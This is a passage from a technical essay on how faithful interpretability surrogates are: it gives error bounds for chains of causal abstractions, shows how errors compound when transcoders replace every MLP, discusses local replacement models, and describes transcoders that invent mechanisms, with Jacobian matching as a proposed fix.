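where $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, or half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. For the air conditioners, this allows an excess of about 2.0, and the actual excess is 0.91. They conclude that good steps still give a good whole. That is true when the largest log ratio is small, but two language models can give the same token probabilities that differ by a factor of a million, which makes the limit too loose to be much use.

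### Errors that add up

Rischel and Weichwald's solution is to replace KL divergence with the Jensen–Shannon distance:

$$d_{\mathrm{JS}}(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,A)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,A)},\qquad A=\tfrac12(P+Q).$$

Each distribution is compared with the average of the two, so each probability is at most twice the one it is compared with, and a single outcome can't make the distance arbitrarily large. To interpret the distance, we can imagine that someone flips a fair coin, draws an outcome from $P$ on heads or from $Q$ on tails, and reveals only the outcome. The squared distance is the amount of information the outcome gives about the coin flip.

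Unlike KL divergence, this distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from $P$ to $R$ is at most the distance from $P$ to $Q$ plus the distance from $Q$ to $R$. To measure a surrogate's error, Rischel and Weichwald intervene on the surrogate, make a corresponding intervention on the model it replaced, and translate the result into the surrogate's terms. The error is the largest distance between the two outcomes over all interventions. If one intervention on the surrogate could correspond to several on the other model, as "raise total cholesterol" could correspond to several diets, the researcher must specify how likely each one is. The error of a chain is then at most the sum of the errors of its steps.

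In the air-conditioner example, the two steps have errors of 0.20 and 0.22, and the whole chain has an error of 0.37, which is below their sum of 0.42. With the natural logarithms used here, the distance can't exceed 0.83, so 0.37 is still a large error, as expected when one model predicts 39% and the other 1.2%, and $M''$ is not a good surrogate. But someone who saw only the two steps would have known from their sum that the total error might be this large.

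Méloux and colleagues prove a similar bound for the Causal Abstraction Error, which averages over interventions instead of taking the worst one. With total variation as the distance,

$$\mathrm{CAE}(M,M'')\le \mathrm{CAE}(M,M')+\mathrm{CAE}(M',M'').$$

The proof starts with a random intervention $\mu$ on $M$. Let $\nu=\tau(\mu)$ be its translation for $M'$, and $\rho=\tau'(\nu)$ its translation for $M''$. This gives three distributions, all in the vocabulary of $M''$:

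$$P=M''(\mathrm{do}(\rho)),\qquad Q=\tau'\big(M'(\mathrm{do}(\nu))\big),\qquad R=\tau'\big(\tau(M(\mathrm{do}(\mu)))\big).$$

By the triangle inequality,

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,R)\le D_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q)+D_{\mathrm{TV}}(Q,R).$$

The left side, averaged over $\mu$, is the error of the whole chain. We got $Q$ and $R$ by applying the same translation $\tau'$ to two distributions. A translation can merge outcomes but can't split them, so it never increases the total variation distance. $D_{\mathrm{TV}}(Q,R)$ is therefore no larger than the distance before translation, which averages to $\mathrm{CAE}(M,M')$.

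That leaves $D_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q)$, which compares $M''$ with $M'$ under the intervention $\nu$. Its average equals $\mathrm{CAE}(M',M'')$ only if each $\nu$ comes up as often here as it did when someone tested $M''$ against $M'$. Méloux and colleagues call this the assumption of compatible intervention distributions. (When they start from the explanation and look for matching interventions on the original, they assume the counterpart: going down through $M'$ must produce the same mix of interventions on $M$ as going down directly.)

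The bound is easy to break without this assumption. Suppose $M'$ matches $M$ perfectly, and $M''$ matches $M'$ except when two particular features are both active, in which case $M''$ is completely wrong. If 1% of the interventions in the test of $M''$ against $M'$ activate both features, that step has an error of 0.01. If half of the interventions on $M$ activate both, the whole chain has an error of 0.5, although the step errors add up to 0.01.

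### Faithful parts don't make a faithful whole

So far, each step has replaced one whole model with another. A researcher might instead test a single surrogate one piece at a time, but perfect scores on every piece don't guarantee a perfect score for the whole. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023) prove this with two kinds of counterexample in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*.

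In one case, $X$ influences $Y$ and $Y$ influences $Z$, but the original model also has a direct link from $X$ to $Z$ that the surrogate lacks. For example, let $X$ be a coin flip, let $Y$ copy $X$, and let $Z$ be on when $X$ and $Y$ differ. In the surrogate, $Y$ also copies $X$, but $Z$ is an independent coin flip. If we set $X$, then $Y$ follows it in both models. If we set $Y$, then $Z$ is on half the time in both models, because $X$ is still random in the original. Both links therefore have zero error. But if we set $X$ and look at $Z$, it is always off in the original and on half the time in the surrogate.

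In the other kind, the surrogate is right about each of two causes separately but wrong about them together. Suppose two features copy the same coin flip, the original model's output is on when the features differ, and the surrogate treats the output as a coin flip. Setting only one feature leaves the output on half the time in both models. Setting both determines the output in the original but has no effect in the surrogate. A researcher who suppressed one feature at a time would never find the error.

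This differs from a chain of surrogates. In the same paper, Zennaro and colleagues prove that the errors of successive abstractions obey the triangle inequality, so if two successive steps each have zero error, the whole chain does too. Méloux and colleagues seem to conflate the two cases when they write that Zennaro and colleagues' approach stops valid abstractions from composing.

Both cases arise in interpretability. An attribution graph might contain an edge from "Dallas" to "Texas" and another from "Texas" to "Austin". Each edge could pass its own test while the graph misstated the effect of "Dallas" on "Austin" because it omitted a shortcut between them. Lindsey and colleagues did report a shortcut in this case. Testing every combination isn't practical, because even 20 groups of features allow more than three billion ways to pick one set to intervene on and a separate set to observe.

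Two further results limit what we can conclude from a chain's error. Zennaro and colleagues point out that errors can cancel, so a bad $M'$ doesn't prove that $M''$ is bad. For example, if $M'$ reverses an effect and $M''$ reverses it back, $M''$ can match $M$ exactly. They also show that a surrogate with a single variable has zero error on the usual measure, because it contains no effects of one variable on another that could be wrong. Their two-variable model of smoking and health has an error of about 0.385. Replacing it with a one-variable model would reduce the error to 0, but nobody could use the result to learn how smoking affects health. They therefore propose separate measures that translate the surrogate's predictions back into the detailed model's variables, to see how much information the simplification lost.

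### What an additive bound needs

For the errors of the steps to limit the error of the whole, four conditions have to hold.

- Every step uses the same distance, and that distance obeys the triangle inequality.
- Translating results into the next model's terms doesn't enlarge the distance.
- Every step uses the same inputs.
- The interventions match. Those that test $M''$ against $M'$ are the translations of those that test $M'$ against $M$, and if the errors are averages, they also occur equally often.

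The requirement about translation is the least obvious. Rischel and Weichwald give the example of two outcomes that are 1 apart on the scale of one model and 2 apart on the scale of the next. An error of 1 then becomes an error of 2, though nobody has made a new mistake. This can happen with any distance that depends on a chosen scale for the outcomes, which is one of their reasons for preferring the Jensen–Shannon distance to the approach of Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*. (Something similar happens inside a single surrogate when later layers amplify the errors of earlier ones.)

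The usual route from a language model to a published claim meets few of these conditions:

| Replacement | Usual evidence | Data |
|---|---|---|
| MLPs by transcoders | Fraction of variance unexplained | A broad sample of text |
| Original by replacement model | Top-1 agreement or KL divergence | A set of test prompts |
| Replacement model by local replacement model | Exact match, by construction | One prompt |
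| Local replacement model by attribution graph | Replacement and completeness scores | The same prompt |
| Full graph by pruned graph | Share of influence kept | The same prompt |
| Features by named groups | A researcher's judgement | Texts on which the features are active |
| Diagram by sentence | Experiments on the original, if any | A few prompts |

Researchers have no rule for adding a fraction of variance to a share of prompts, let alone to a person's judgement that three features mean the same thing. Even if they used one measure for every step, the result would depend heavily on which measure they chose.

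Top-1 agreement at each step can guarantee a minimum level of agreement across the whole chain. If $M'$ agrees with $M$ on 90% of a set of prompts, and $M''$ agrees with $M'$ on 90% of the same set, then $M''$ agrees with $M$ on at least 80%. If the second figure came from different prompts, the two figures would not guarantee any agreement between $M''$ and $M$.

For squared errors, such as the fraction of variance unexplained, the largest possible total is found by adding the square roots of the errors and squaring the sum. Seven steps with a squared error of 0.01 each, all on the same scale, could therefore produce a total of 0.49, rather than the 0.07 that comes from adding the squared errors directly.

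Cosine similarity is worse because the angles can add up from step to step. Ameisen and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.8 one layer after a perturbation, which is an angle of 37 degrees. If two steps each have a cosine of 0.8, the cosine for the whole chain could be as low as 0.28. With three steps, it could be as low as −0.35, so the surrogate's response would point partly in the wrong direction.

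The interventions don't match either, and most of the evidence in the table involves none. The local replacement model matches the original model exactly only when nothing is perturbed, so even that step can't be counted as having zero error.

Unless errors add from step to step, Rischel and Weichwald note, each surrogate has to be compared directly with the reference model. The Dallas experiments made this comparison for the last link in the chain by swapping "Texas" for "California" inside Claude itself. For that prompt and swap, it doesn't matter how the errors of the seven replacements combine, but the experiment sets no limit on the error for other prompts or interventions.

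## How does error grow when transcoders replace every MLP?

Errors also build up inside a single surrogate. In a replacement model, each transcoder after the first receives an input that earlier transcoders have altered, then adds its own error.

Early tests didn't replace every MLP. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) introduced a way to trace circuits with transcoders. They measured fidelity by putting a single transcoder into the model and recording how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. The other MLPs were unchanged, so errors couldn't accumulate from one transcoder to the next.

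### The equations of a transcoder

The transcoders in that work were per-layer ones. Each turns the MLP's input $x$ into a list of feature activations $z$, and turns those into an estimate $\hat y$ of the MLP's output:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x+b_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \hat y=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z+b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Every feature has an encoder vector (a row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$), which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector (a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$), which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. Training minimizes

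$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(x)-\hat y\|^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i,$$

where the first term penalizes errors and the second keeps most features at zero.

The features of a cross-layer transcoder can also write to later layers. Let $x^\ell$ be the residual stream at the point where the MLP of layer $\ell$ reads it, and $y^\ell$ that MLP's output. In the version by Ameisen and colleagues,

$$a^\ell=\mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x^\ell),\qquad \hat y^\ell=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

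JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. The matrix $W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}$ holds the decoder vectors that the features of layer $\ell'$ use to write to layer $\ell$. Their 18-layer model has 17 MLPs, so a cross-layer transcoder for it needs 153 of these matrices, while per-layer transcoders need 17.

Training minimizes the sum of two losses:

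$$L_{\mathrm{MSE}}=\sum_\ell\|\hat y^\ell-y^\ell\|^2,\qquad L_{\mathrm{sparsity}}=\lambda\sum_\ell\sum_i\tanh\!\big(c\,\|W^\ell_{\mathrm{dec},i}\|\,a^\ell_i\big).$$

Tanh rises steadily at first and levels off at 1, so a very active feature adds hardly more to the second loss than a moderately active one. This loss is therefore roughly proportional to the number of active features. It includes the length of each feature's decoder vectors, $\|W^\ell_{\mathrm{dec},i}\|$, because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by making all activations tiny and all decoder vectors long.

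During training, both $x^\ell$ and $y^\ell$ come from the original model, so the first loss measures errors only on inputs that model produces. Once the transcoder replaces the MLPs, it reads a residual stream that contains its own earlier errors, which it was not trained to handle.

### A bound on the growth

Let $h_\ell$ be the original's residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $\tilde h_\ell$ the replacement model's. The next layer adds $F(h_\ell)$ to the stream in the original and $G(\tilde h_\ell)$ in the replacement model, counting attention as part of the layer. The difference between the two streams is then

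$$h_{\ell+1}-\tilde h_{\ell+1}=\underbrace{h_\ell-\tilde h_\ell}_{\text{old error}}+\underbrace{F(h_\ell)-G(h_\ell)}_{\text{new error}}+\underbrace{G(h_\ell)-G(\tilde h_\ell)}_{\text{effect of the altered input}}.$$

Let $d_\ell$ be the length of the old error, and let $e$ be the largest new error that any layer makes when it gets the original's input. Suppose also that the surrogate layer never magnifies a difference between two inputs by more than a factor $K$, its Lipschitz constant. The triangle inequality then gives

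$$d_{\ell+1}\le(1+K)\,d_\ell+e.$$

Both models start from the same input, so $d_0=0$, and after $L$ layers

$$d_L\le e\,\frac{(1+K)^L-1}{K}.$$

With $e=0.01$, $K=0.1$ and 20 layers, the limit is 0.57. If errors just added up, it would be 0.20. Early errors matter most because more layers can magnify them. The first layer's error can grow from 0.01 to 0.06 by the end, while the last layer's stays at 0.01.

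This is a worst case. If nothing magnified the errors and they all pointed in unrelated directions, their total length would be only about 0.045. The stream itself also tends to grow. Ameisen and colleagues observed roughly exponential growth with depth in their 18-layer model, and since each layer normalizes the stream before reading it, the error matters only in proportion to the stream's length. A stream that starts at length 1 and grows by 10% per layer has a length of 6.7 after 20 layers, so an error of 0.57 would be about 9% of it. (The new errors would probably grow with the stream, though, which makes this figure too optimistic.)

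For JumpReLU features, no finite $K$ exists. If a feature's threshold is 1, an input of 0.999 gives 0 and an input of 1.001 gives 1.001, so a difference of 0.002 becomes a difference of about 1. The ratio grows without limit as the two inputs approach the threshold. The bound therefore needs an extra term for every feature that wrongly switches on or off. Each such feature can add an error as large as its threshold times the length of its decoder vector, however small the difference that switched it. Transcoders that keep only the $k$ most active features have the same problem, since a tiny change can alter which features are kept. Plain ReLU features have a finite $K$, but it may be large.

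The bound also suggests why cross-layer transcoders might help. If we ignore attention, their output at a layer depends on features from that layer and all earlier ones, so the term $K d_\ell$ becomes a sum $\sum_{i\le\ell}K_i d_i$. For the same total sensitivity, this sum is smaller because the stream has accumulated less error at earlier layers. If every output depended only on first-layer features, errors would add rather than compound, but $e$ would be much larger because the first layer contains too little information to predict a late MLP's output.

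### Agreement after full replacement

The largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of 11.5%. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average of 235 active features per token and an error of 21.7%. If these percentages measure squared error, as the fraction of variance unexplained does, the typical error was about 34% as long as the typical variation in an MLP's output for the 18-layer model and 47% as long for Haiku.

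The 50% agreement with the original model's next token comes from the 10-million-feature transcoder for the 18-layer model. The test excluded both the prompts where agreement was easiest and those the original model got wrong, where agreement may be harder, so agreement on ordinary text could be quite different.

Four groups have since published results for other replacement models. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao et al., 2026) tested four sizes of the language model Qwen-3. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) studied FLUX.1, which generates images from text. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos et al., 2026) studied CLIP, which can label images. *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* (Tsui, Talreja et al., 2026) studied ESM2, a language model for protein sequences.

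| Original model | What transcoders replaced | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer language model | All MLPs | Same next token as the original, harder prompts only | 50% |
| Qwen-3 (0.6 to 14 billion parameters) | All MLPs | Same next token as the original, partway through a structured answer | 97.3% to 98.7% |
| FLUX.1 | The MLPs in 16 of 57 blocks | Cosine similarity to the original's final output, before its conversion to pixels | 0.78 |
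| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | All MLPs | Correct labels on a set of small photographs | 51.1% (original: 61.7%) |
| ESM2 (8 million parameters) | All MLPs, with attention outputs copied from the original | F1 score for recognizing protein families | 0.82 (original: 0.92) |

These surrogates shouldn't be ranked by their scores, because the two language-model tests used the same measure on very different prompts. The top token can change only if the surrogate's errors exceed the gap between the two highest logits. That gap is at least 4.6 when the original model gives its first choice a probability of 99%, but only 0.2 when it is split 55% to 45% between two tokens. Ameisen and colleagues excluded cases where the original was confident. Mao and colleagues used prompts that stopped just before the key word of an answer in a fixed format, and in one of their three tasks that word had to be one of four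 commands. They tested each model on 150 prompts, so 98.7% means two misses and 97.3% means four. In describing the test, they also don't say whether they added the transcoders' errors back in, which would have made agreement almost automatic.

Mao and colleagues found no circuit for extracting facts in the smallest Qwen model, and argue that the 98.7% agreement rules out a poor transcoder as the reason. I think this conclusion is too strong, because the outputs could agree even if the transcoder's features divide up the computation differently from the original.

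FLUX.1 kept 41 of its 57 blocks unchanged, but it runs its whole network four times to produce an image, so errors in the first run affect the next three. The replacement model's images had the same composition and style as the original's and differed mainly in textures, small objects and sharp edges. Whether 0.78 is good enough therefore depends on what one wants to explain.

The CLIP and ESM2 figures compare the surrogates' answers with the correct ones, not with the original models' answers. Two models that are each right 61.7% of the time could in principle disagree on 77% of the images. Higher accuracy doesn't mean better fidelity either, because a surrogate that corrects the original's mistakes no longer matches it and can't be used to study those mistakes. Chatzoudis and colleagues report that some replacements slightly improved CLIP's accuracy. Tsui and colleagues found that their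 surrogate did about as well as ESM2 or slightly better on protein families that ESM2 recognized poorly, which they attribute to the removal of noise.

Tsui and colleagues also copied the original model's attention outputs into their ESM2 surrogate at every layer, so an error at one position in the protein could never spread to another. When they instead computed attention from the surrogate's altered residual stream, performance fell substantially. A third version performed best. In that version, every transcoder layer read the original model's residual stream, and the surrogate only had to reconstruct the last MLP's output. We would expect this order if compounding error causes much of the performance loss.

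### Cross-layer against per-layer

Ameisen and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders matched the original model's next token more often than per-layer transcoders with the same number of features. Their attribution graphs also had higher replacement scores. For one prompt, the replacement score was 0.61 with cross-layer transcoders and 0.37 with per-layer ones, while completeness was almost equal at 0.80 and 0.78. On average over the test prompts, switching to cross-layer transcoders improved these scores more than any increase in the number of features.

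Much of the gap in replacement scores may come from path length. When several layers in a row strengthen the same signal, per-layer transcoders need a feature at each layer, while a cross-layer transcoder can use a single feature. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. If each step keeps about 80% of the influence, 60% remains after 2.3 steps, and if each keeps 78%, 40% remains after 3.7. These totals are close to the two replacement scores, although the scores come from a different prompt. If the original model does take the extra steps, leaving them out makes the cross-layer transcoder less faithful, even though it may be the main reason for its higher score.

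Results for other models are mixed. For ESM2, the F1 score was 0.82 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.50 with per-layer ones, but the difference was small for predicting the effects of mutations (rank correlations of 0.41 and 0.38, compared with 0.50 for ESM2 itself). For CLIP, per-layer transcoders did slightly better, with 53.9% of labels correct compared with 51.1% for a cross-layer one. Chatzoudis and colleagues also found that in the parts of CLIP that process image patches, each layer's output depended mostly on features of that same layer, so links between layers would have had little to add.

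### Where the errors fall

A single reconstruction error for a whole model doesn't show how much the error varies between layers. In CLIP, which has 12 layers, the cross-layer transcoder explained at least 96% of the variance in the first and last MLPs, but only about 86% around the eighth to tenth. Yet accuracy was still 62.1% after the last five MLPs were replaced, including the worst-fitted ones. It fell to 54.8% with the last nine replaced and 51.1% with all twelve. The loss of accuracy therefore didn't follow the size of the local errors, probably because late errors have few layers left in which to grow.

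Error also depends on the position where transcoders replace the MLPs. CLIP labels an image from the final state of one extra position, which collects information from the patches. When transcoders replaced the MLPs at that position only, accuracy stayed at 61.7% even with all twelve layers replaced. In FLUX.1, the transcoders' squared error was between 0.1% and 1.1% of the variance for text positions, but between 4% and 30% for image positions.

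A few extreme values can also dominate the error. The typical size of an MLP output in FLUX.1 was between 0.4 and 5.6, depending on the layer, but individual values reached about 1,500. With a squared loss, a 1% error on a value of 1,500 adds as much to the loss as 225 errors of size 1.

Some of the error comes from concepts that have no transcoder feature. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even their largest transcoders have too few features to cover every concept the model may represent, and that errors are likely to be worse on unusual text. When they traced a request with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. If a concept has no feature at one layer, it may well have none at the neighbouring layers either. The resulting errors would tend to point in similar directions and add up, unlike the unrelated errors that gave the total of 0.045.

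### Adding the errors back

A replacement model that gets half of the harder tokens wrong is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt in five steps.

1. Run the original model on the prompt. At every layer, record the attention pattern (how much each position draws on each other position), the number by which each normalization divides, and the MLP's input and output.
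2. Fix the attention patterns. Information still moves between positions, but always in the recorded proportions.
3. Fix the divisors, so that each normalization only multiplies by a constant.
4. Put the transcoder in place of each MLP, and compute what it misses on the recorded activations, $\varepsilon^\ell=y^\ell-\hat y^\ell$.
5. Add $\varepsilon^\ell$ to the output of layer $\ell$ as a constant. In the attribution graph, these constants are the error nodes.

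The result is

$$\tilde h_\ell=\tilde h_{\ell-1}+\mathrm{Attn}^{\mathrm{fixed}}_\ell(\tilde h_{\ell-1})+\hat y^\ell+\varepsilon^\ell.$$

The only nonlinear step left is the one that turns each feature on or off. As long as the same features are on, effects add linearly, which makes the edges of the graph well defined. Fixed attention and error nodes can both hide part of a mechanism, but the replacement still matches the original model.

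The match is exact because the two models start with the same stream and every layer keeps their streams equal. If the streams are equal when they enter a layer, attention adds the same vector to both, because the patterns and divisors are fixed at their recorded values. The transcoder then produces $\hat y^\ell$ and the constant adds $y^\ell-\hat y^\ell$. The total is $y^\ell$, the original MLP's output, so the streams are still equal when they leave the layer.

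The quality of the transcoder doesn't matter here, so when Mazur and colleagues compute the edges of a graph for FLUX.1, they insert the recorded MLP outputs instead of running the transcoders.

In practice, computers round numbers, and even rounding errors can grow. Mazur and colleagues used the local replacement model for one of FLUX.1's four runs and the original model for the other three. When the replacement was used for the last run, the final output was practically identical to the original's. When it was used for the first, and the original then ran three more times on the result, the mean squared difference was about 300 times larger and the cosine similarity fell to 0.985.

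The local replacement model can match the original model on one input and differ from it on others. Suppose the original computes $a^2$ and the transcoder has learned $3a-1$. At $a=2$, the original gives 4 and the transcoder gives 5, so the error node is $-1$. The local replacement model then computes $3a-1-1=3a-2$, which also gives 4 at $a=2$. At $a=3$, it gives 7, but the original gives 9.

Ameisen and colleagues' comparison with a Taylor approximation is a little generous, because the error node corrects only the value and not the slope. The first-order Taylor approximation of $a^2$ at 2 is $4a-4$, which matches both the value and the slope at that point and gives 8 at $a=3$. With the error node, the slope is still the transcoder's 3 instead of the original's 4, and the edges of an attribution graph depend on these slopes.

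### Perturbing both models

Errors in the response to a perturbation compound as well. Let $\Delta_\ell$ be the change that a perturbation makes to the original's stream after layer $\ell$, and $\tilde\Delta_\ell$ the change in the local replacement model. The constants cancel when we subtract the unperturbed run, and the earlier derivation gives

$$\|\Delta_{\ell+1}-\tilde\Delta_{\ell+1}\|\le(1+K)\,\|\Delta_\ell-\tilde\Delta_\ell\|+m,$$

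where

$$m=\big\|[F(h_\ell+\Delta_\ell)-F(h_\ell)]-[G(h_\ell+\Delta_\ell)-G(h_\ell)]\big\|$$

is the difference between the two layers' responses to the same change. In the example with $a^2$, moving from 2 to 3 raises the original's output by 5 and the surrogate's by 3, so $m=2$.

Neither of the transcoder's losses contains $m$. Low reconstruction error still limits $m$ somewhat, because if the error is at most $e$ both before and after the perturbation, $m$ can't exceed $2e$. But this bound is weak for small perturbations, since with $e=0.01$ the surrogate could entirely miss a response of size 0.02.

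Ameisen and colleagues tested this on their 18-layer model. They perturbed one token position at a time by pushing the residual stream along a feature's encoder vector, pushing it in a random direction, or changing an earlier feature. They consider the last method the most similar to normal operation. One layer later, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalized error was about 0.4, though for some layers and kinds of perturbation the cosine similarity was closer to 0.6.

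With a cosine of 0.8, the normalized error can't be below 0.36, whatever the size of the surrogate's response. An error of 0.4 therefore means the size was nearly optimal and most of the error was in the direction. Over further layers, the direction got gradually worse, while the size became very inaccurate. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed divisors cause the error in size. If a perturbation doubles the length of the stream without changing its direction, normalization in the original model removes the change completely. The local replacement model still divides by the old length, so the next layer gets an input twice as large.

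Larger transcoders had lower reconstruction errors and more often predicted the same next token as the original model, but their responses matched the original's slightly less well in direction and clearly less well in size. Cross-layer transcoders had no clear advantage over per-layer ones. The two had similar cosines, and the per-layer transcoders had a lower normalized error after one layer but lost accuracy slightly faster over several layers. By this test, the changes that improved output fidelity did little or nothing for mechanistic faithfulness.

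A test of individual features gave a more favourable result. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in the graph, one at a time, in the original model and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked the effects by size perfectly. However, they compared only the sizes of the effects, so the correlation does not measure whether the graph correctly predicted if a feature would strengthen or weaken another.

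## When does a transcoder invent a mechanism?

It is hard to prove that a transcoder for a language model has invented a mechanism, because nobody knows the MLP's true mechanism in advance. Olah's toy case avoids this problem because the original model's mechanism is known and can be written on one line.

### A memorized data point

The original in the toy case turns each coordinate of its input into its absolute value, using two ReLU neurons per coordinate:

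$$y_i=|x_i|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

In the training data, each coordinate is either 0 or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly these two features for every coordinate.

Olah then made one data point, $p=(1,1,1,0,0,\ldots)$, turn up again and again in the training data. The transcoder developed an extra feature, which adds this to the output:

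$$p\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha\,p\cdot x-b).$$

The feature detects $p$ and writes out $p$. With $\alpha=1$ and $b=2$, for example, its activation on $p$ is $3-2=1$, so it outputs $p$ exactly. It stays off for any input whose first three coordinates add up to 2 or less. Nothing in the original treats $p$ differently from other inputs, so anyone who took this feature as a description of the original would wrongly conclude that it had memorized $p$.

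For such a feature to form when the original has memorized nothing, the data point must recur, and training must push the transcoder to use few features at a time. The accurate solution needs three active features on $p$, while the memorizing solution needs only one. If the sparsity loss adds about $s$ for each active feature, memorizing $p$ lowers the loss by $2s$ every time $p$ comes up, or by $2rs$ on average if $p$ makes up a share $r$ of the data. The reconstruction loss on $p$ doesn't offset this reduction, because both solutions have no error there.

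Memorizing $p$ increases the loss on other inputs. The three ordinary features have to switch off on $p$, and Olah found that their directions rotated to do this. For example, the first feature could respond to $x_1-\tfrac12x_2-\tfrac12x_3$ instead of $x_1$. It would then give 0 on $p$ and still give the right answer when only $x_1$ is active. But if $x_2=-0.8$ and the rest are 0, it would give 0.4 when it should give 0. Memorizing lowers the total loss once $2rs$ exceeds the added loss on other inputs, which fits Olah's finding that the product of repetition and sparsity pressure controls how much memorization appears. A repetition rate of 5% was enough to produce the memorizing feature.

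A feature like this can be correct. Language models very likely memorize some of their training data, and a faithful transcoder would need features that do the same. The feature and the reconstruction error on $p$ look the same whether or not the language model memorized the data.

### Matching the Jacobian

The derivatives at $p$ do distinguish the two mechanisms. If we raise $x_1$ slightly, only the first output of the original rises. In the transcoder all three rise, because the memorizing feature responds to the sum. For the first three coordinates, and with $\alpha=1$, the Jacobians are

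$$J_M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_S=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Their cosine similarity is 0.58, although the outputs are identical.

Olah's remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the squared difference $\|J_M-J_S\|_F^2$ to the training loss. Here it equals 6, one for each wrong entry. Computing it directly would be extremely expensive for a language model, since a layer with 2,560 inputs and outputs has a Jacobian of 6.6 million entries for every token. Random vectors give a cheap estimate. Let $D=J_M-J_S$, and let $v$ have independent entries with mean 0 and variance 1. Then

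$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Dv\|^2=\mathbb{E}\,[v^\top D^\top D\,v]=\mathrm{tr}(D^\top D)=\|D\|_F^2.$$

$Dv$ is the difference between the two models' responses to a small push in the direction $v$, and computing it doesn't require the full matrices. In the toy case, let each entry of $v$ be 1 or −1 at random. The three signs agree in two of the eight combinations, which gives $\|Dv\|^2=12$. The other six give 4, so the average is 6, which equals the sum of the squared entries of $D$.

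With this extra loss, the memorizing feature disappeared. The features for the first three coordinates were still slightly rotated, so the repair wasn't perfect.

A transcoder can also reduce the new loss without learning the right mechanism. A feature that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(100x-99.99)$ has an activation of only 0.01 at $x=1$, but a slope of 100. Such features barely increase a penalty on the size of activations, so a transcoder could use them to adjust its derivatives. Researchers who study adversarial attacks call a similar trick gradient masking. Olah reports that the tanh penalty, which roughly counts active features, helps significantly. Another option is to penalize each feature's contribution to the Jacobian, which depends on the lengths of its encoder and decoder vectors.

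Even a faithful transcoder shouldn't match the original model's Jacobian perfectly if the original uses superposition. Suppose one concept is active, and the original spreads it over ten neurons that also help to represent other concepts. Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large singular value (a strong response along one direction) for the active concept and nine small ones for the other things those neurons represent. A transcoder that copied all ten singular values would model side effects of superposition as part of the computation.

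Sparse transcoders can't match the whole Jacobian, because each active feature responds to only one input direction. 50 active features can therefore respond to at most 50 independent directions out of 2,560. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues tested transcoders on the 18-layer model from *Circuit Tracing* and found that the similarity between the two Jacobians seemed to fall as transcoders got larger. They also suspect that transcoders misdescribe arithmetic. Their transcoders broke addition into "lookup table" features for single facts, such as a sum of digits 6 and 9 ending in 5, whereas other research suggests that transformers arrange numbers geometrically and add them with simple transformations. They call the lookup table accurate in some sense, but say that it misses key structure.

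### Features that copy neurons

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) studies 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. It finds that many transcoder features are near-copies of single neurons, and argues that these copies may be the only part of a transcoder that consistently corresponds to the original model.

To compare a feature with a neuron, they needed an encoder direction for the neuron. Each neuron in these models multiplies two readings of the input:

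$$a=\sigma(g)\,u,\qquad g=w_{\mathrm{gate}}\cdot x,\quad u=w_{\mathrm{up}}\cdot x,$$

where $\sigma$ is a smooth version of ReLU. When $g$ is large, $\sigma(g)\approx g$, so the gradient of $a$ is about $u\,w_{\mathrm{gate}}+g\,w_{\mathrm{up}}$. If $g$ and $u$ are also similar in size, the neuron responds mainly to $w_{\mathrm{up}}+w_{\mathrm{gate}}$ when $u$ is positive and to $w_{\mathrm{up}}-w_{\mathrm{gate}}$ when $u$ is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two units, one for each sign. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above a threshold (0.6 or 0.7) with those of the same neuron. Chance matches are very unlikely, since two random directions in 2,560 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

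Two thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 6% of the features in the smallest model's transcoder and 37% in the largest model's. They accounted for 58% and 83% of all activations, because they were active far more often than other features. They were much rarer in early layers. In the last third of the layers, neuron features made up at least 40% of the feature nodes in attribution graphs for all but one transcoder.

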